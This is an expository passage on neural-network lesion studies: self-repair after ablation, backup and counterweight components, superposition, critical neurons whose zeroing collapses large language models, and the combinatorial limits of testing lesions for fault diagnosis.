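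Deleting a single part often has little effect in other networks too. According to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), networks with a residual stream behave like collections of many shorter networks, so removing one block does little damage. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) cites earlier work in which removing single attention heads caused no significant loss of performance. Roll and colleagues detected no symptoms after removing one matrix from one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model.

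The usual remedy is to lesion several components together. This works only if the group includes every component that can do the job, and experimenters rarely know in advance which ones can.

### Compensation within one forward pass

A lesion can also change what later components do. In self-repair, these later components compensate for the missing one while the network is processing the same token, without retraining.

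In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured how later layers compensate for a lesion in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave the model 1,209 prompts about facts and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. In some cases, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer. Some late feed-forward layers normally lower the score of the most likely token, and after the lesion they lowered it less. When the lesion was in the middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score.

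Some researchers had suspected that such backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so its backups must have another cause.

Self-repair can make a lesion understate a component's role. Suppose head A adds 2.0 to the score for "Austin", a later neuron N subtracts 1.4 in response to A, and the rest of the network adds 3.0, for a total of 3.6. Removing A also removes N's subtraction, so the score falls to 3.0. The lesion lowers the score by only 0.6, although A contributed 2.0 directly.

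Rushing and Nanda define the amount of self-repair as

self-repair = (change in the final score) − (change in the component's direct contribution)

In the example, this is −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4. We can recover A's direct contribution by holding N at its normal value of −1.4 during the lesion, which makes the score fall by 2.0, to 1.6. A's importance can be measured either by the drop of 2.0, which is what A writes to the stream, or by the drop of 0.6, which is how much the answer depends on A.

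"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured self-repair, in which the rest of a model compensates for a lesion, by lesioning single attention heads in several model families on ordinary text. Self-repair was common in later layers but incomplete, and it varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the correct token's score was higher after the lesion than before.

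Some of the repair came from LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream before the model calculates its final scores. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies what remains. For example, if the correct token has a score of 15 and a head contributes 0.5 of it, removing the head leaves 14.5. If the lesion also increases the scaling by 2%, the score becomes 14.79, so it falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5 even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that LayerNorm makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average.

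Components that normally make the answer less likely account for much of the rest. In GPT-2 small, three heads help the model choose the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair after their removal to two later heads that normally counteract them.

### Backups and counterweights

Removing a component completely can't reveal whether a backup switched on or an opposing component merely relaxed. Suppose A is at full strength, half strength or zero, and a later component contributes the following amounts to the score:

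| Strength of A | Counterweight | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −1.4 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.7 | 0 |
| 0% | 0 | 1.4 |

Both contributions rise by 1.4 between the first row and the last. Only the partial lesion separates them.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, applied this idea to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether statements were true or false. They paired each statement with one of the opposite truth value. If a neuron's activation is a for one statement and a′ for its partner, replacing a with v gives a dose of

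λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a), where m = (a + a′)/2

A dose of 1 leaves a neuron's activation unchanged, a dose of 0 removes the difference between true and false, and a dose of −1 replaces the activation with the one from the statement's true or false partner. If a neuron has an activation of 8 for a true statement and 4 for its false partner, setting it to zero is a dose of −3. This lesion produces an exaggerated signal for "false" instead of removing the neuron's signal.

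In each model, one or two neurons carried 53–57% of the preference for the correct verdict. The researchers varied the strength of the intervention on these neurons and measured how 81 later neurons and other directions responded. Of these, 68 responded reliably and roughly linearly: 52 opposed the signal and 16 passed it on. This fits the view that most of the opposition exists before the lesion and fades in proportion to the lost signal.

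The researchers selected directions associated with words for truth and falsity, so the high share of counterweights may not be typical. The linear relationship also held only for doses between −1 and 1, and many ordinary lesions fall outside that range. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the passive release of opposition, but their results don't rule out that some backups do switch on.

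They also found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate would suggest. But the two studies used different lesions, and replacing an activation with its partner's may not shrink the residual stream as much as removing a head's useful output does.

Neighbouring layers often seem to oppose each other, even in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what each layer adds to the residual stream and found that adjacent layers partly cancelled each other in five of seven model families. The average cosine similarity between their contributions was about −0.2, so when two contributions are the same size, the second cancels about a fifth of the first.

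When the researchers doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, some layers instead added one in the same direction. The effect was absent in GPT-2, where researchers first observed self-repair, so cancellation between neighbouring layers can't explain every case.

The depth of a lesion also affects how much of the lost signal the network can rebuild. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) describes an experiment that erased a signal produced by the interaction of two updates to a model. Erasing it at depths 3–8 changed the output measure by less than 0.01. At depth 25, the change was larger, at 0.037–0.058, because fewer layers remained to restore the signal.

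A control can show whether compensation depends on the information lost or only on the size of the disturbance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* compares removing blocks from an image model with disturbances of the same size, in the same place, that are unrelated to what the blocks computed. Compensation depended on the blocks' content, not on the size of the disturbance. Experiments on language models could use the same control.

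Self-repair is a bigger problem for explaining a healthy network than for predicting the errors of a damaged one. If a fault silences head A exactly as the lesion did, later layers compensate in the same way, so the lesion predicts the right errors. But compensation leaves an operator with fewer errors to work from, and those errors may change considerably with the choice of prompts. Measuring activations immediately after the suspected component avoids this problem, because those activations are computed before later layers compensate.

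### One unit, several features

Even a lesion with clear effects may not correspond to one lost representation. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. These directions overlap, but the features interfere little with each other if few are active at once.

Suppose two units represent three features with directions 120 degrees apart:

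d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Later layers read a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction and ignoring negative results. If only feature 1 is active, the readings for the three features are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the network correctly detects only feature 1.

Lesioning either unit affects more than one feature:

| Active feature | Correct reading when intact | After removing unit 1 | After removing unit 2 |
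|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25, same as for feature 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25, same as for feature 2 |

Removing unit 1 eliminates feature 1 and weakens the network's signal for features 2 and 3. If unit 2 is removed instead, the network can no longer tell features 2 and 3 apart. If those two features represented a chemical element and a rule of French grammar, errors in chemistry and French would appear together, even though the subjects share only the damaged unit. An observer could easily mistake these joint errors for evidence of a shared representation.

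Lesioning a direction gives more control over which feature disappears. Removing d₂ from every activation eliminates feature 2, but it also reduces the readings of features 1 and 3 to 0.75, because their directions overlap with d₂.

A sparse autoencoder can make the lesion more selective. The experimenter subtracts feature 2 only when the autoencoder detects it, so inputs that contain only feature 1 or feature 3 stay the same. This method depends on the autoencoder having found the right features, and it leaves out whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

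Patrawala and colleagues also suggest that a layer may produce several candidate features, some of which the next layer removes because they don't fit the context. An autoencoder trained on one layer can't distinguish these temporary features from lasting ones, and lesioning a temporary one might cause no errors. Such temporary features could help explain an earlier finding they cite, in which a language model rated more than half of a text's active features as irrelevant or only vaguely related to it. They did not test this explanation directly.

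Hardware faults change weights rather than features. A catalogue of feature lesions may therefore be good for describing what a damaged model has lost but poor for locating the damage. An operator still needs to lesion the weights themselves to locate it, and each of those lesions may disturb many features.

### A few neurons on which everything depends

Some lesions instead cause so many errors that we can no longer tell from them what was lost. Yu and colleagues found single weights whose removal severely damages a language model, and called them "super weights". Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, then looked for small groups of neurons with this effect in 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

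They added noise to a short text, ranked neurons by how much their activations changed, and zeroed the neurons in that order until the model's perplexity rose at least tenfold. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

Larger models did not consistently need more lesions to collapse, as the results for one family, Qwen2.5, show:

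| Parameters (billions) | Neurons zeroed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 18.2 | 1,760,000 |
| 1.5 | 11 | 12.4 | 401 |
| 3 | 5 | 11.2 | 3,340 |
| 7 | 10 | 9.8 | 96,400 |
| 14 | 4 | 7.7 | 2,390 |
| 32 | 45 | 7.4 | 101 |
| 72 | 3 | 10.2 | 22,400 |

The paper's abstract links an increase of 20 orders of magnitude to a 72-billion-parameter model, but its detailed results report that increase for the much smaller Gemma-7B.

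In three models with 70 or 72 billion parameters, these lesions reduced scores to zero on seven benchmarks, including tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and following instructions. Random guessing would score above zero on the multiple-choice tests, so the models had probably stopped giving valid answers. An error profile from such a model would be nearly useless for identifying which of these abilities the lesioned neurons support. Qin and colleagues conclude that the neurons control core language processing.

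The method of lesioning may explain part of the collapse in performance. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, zeroing four neurons raised perplexity from 17.9 to about 1.59 million. Giving equal probability to every token in the model's vocabulary would result in a perplexity of only about 128,000, the size of that vocabulary. The lesioned model must therefore have strongly favored wrong tokens, which suggests that the zeros disrupted later layers as well as removing information.

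Replacing the four neurons with their average activations would help separate these effects. Qin and colleagues instead repeated some lesions with 16-, 32- and 64-bit numbers and got almost identical results. This rules out rounding errors, but it doesn't show that a value of zero is normal for these neurons.

The same four neurons are also an extreme example of what single lesions can miss:

| Neurons zeroed | Highest perplexity for any combination |
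|---|---|
| 0 | 17.9 |
| 1 | 18.5 |
| 2 | 19.7 |
| 3 | 24.9 |
| 4 | 1,590,000 |

An experimenter who lesioned every neuron, every pair and every group of three in this set would find that none of these lesions caused much impairment.

Milder lesions cause more specific errors, but the range of lesion sizes between no effect and collapse may be narrow and can differ greatly between models. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) masked neurons one after another in two models that describe images, and both models' answers deteriorated before becoming unusable. For pictures of cars, LLaVA-1.5 collapsed after about five neurons were masked and InstructBLIP after about 1,200, although both have about 7 billion parameters. A standard lesion of 100 neurons would therefore have made only LLaVA-1.5 collapse.

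Critical neurons are easier to deal with for an operator than for a researcher who wants to know what they do. The operator can find them in the reference model before deployment and check them first after a collapse. Qin and colleagues report that the neurons' positions stayed the same after fine-tuning, so a list of them might remain useful after an update. However, the number that must be lesioned to cause a collapse can change. It was seven in Llama-3.3-70B but three in the reasoning model that DeepSeek made from it.

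### More combinations than anyone can test

Redundant components and groups of critical neurons are both reasons to lesion several parts together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A model with 80 layers of 64 attention heads has 5,120 heads. The number of pairs is

5,120 × 5,119 / 2 = 13,104,640

There are about 22 billion groups of three heads. If testing one lesion takes a minute, testing every single head takes less than four days, every pair 25 years, and every group of three more than 42,000 years. Parallel computing can make testing the pairs feasible, but not the larger groups. The problem is far worse for neurons, because the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model has more than 1.1 billion of them.

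Random sampling can show how common interactions are, but it is a poor way to find rare ones. If an experimenter tests 10,000 random pairs and none of them interacts, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of all pairs do. That still allows about 3,900 interacting pairs.

Ranking neurons makes the search for a critical group manageable. Qin and colleagues zeroed neurons in order of their sensitivity to noise, so they had to test at most one new group for each additional neuron. Ranking by the size of activations or gradients did much worse in their comparison, even with 1,000 neurons zeroed. But this kind of search can find a critical group without showing that it is the only one, and a group of neurons that are individually unremarkable may never reach the top of the ranking.

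Diagnosis requires a catalogue of lesions and the errors they cause, which large models have mostly lacked. Roll and colleagues did their main experiments on models with about a billion parameters. Yang and colleagues used a 13-billion-parameter language model, and their solver rarely recovered the exact layer. Qin and colleagues tested much larger models, but searched for lesions that cause collapse rather than lesions with different error profiles. Their results are good evidence that size does not protect a model from severe damage, but little evidence about whether mild damage to a 70-billion-parameter model would leave recognisable errors.

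### Models that choose their parts or revise their answers

Mixture-of-experts models further complicate lesion analysis because a lesion to an expert acts only on the tokens that the router sends to it. In OLMoE, an average expert processes one token in eight.

The effect also depends on how the experimenter disables an expert. Overwriting its weights with random numbers, as Wang and colleagues did, imitates corrupted weights, since the router can still select the expert, which then adds nonsense to the residual stream. Preventing the router from selecting the expert tests how well the other experts can substitute, because one of them takes its place. Recording which experts process each token would show whether a prompt could reveal the damage.

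Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, can also correct their own mistakes. This differs from self-repair because the correction happens over many tokens and appears in the text. Suppose a lesion causes mistakes in the intermediate steps of 20% of answers, and the model corrects them in three quarters of those answers. The lesion will then make only 5% of final answers wrong, so a test that scores only final answers will miss most of its effect. Experimenters should also score the intermediate steps and count corrections as a possible symptom.

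Generating long outputs can also worsen the effects of damage. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* attributes collapse partly to errors that accumulate as a model reads its own output. Whether a damaged reasoning model recovers or gets worse may depend on whether the components it needs to recognise a mistake are intact.

Qin and colleagues tested, among others, six models trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and all six collapsed after losing 3 to 28 neurons. Their main measure was perplexity on existing text, which gives a model no opportunity to revise anything. The largest of the six also had to write its own answers on the seven benchmarks, but it scored zero on all of them, so the lesion was too severe to test whether a moderately damaged model can correct itself.
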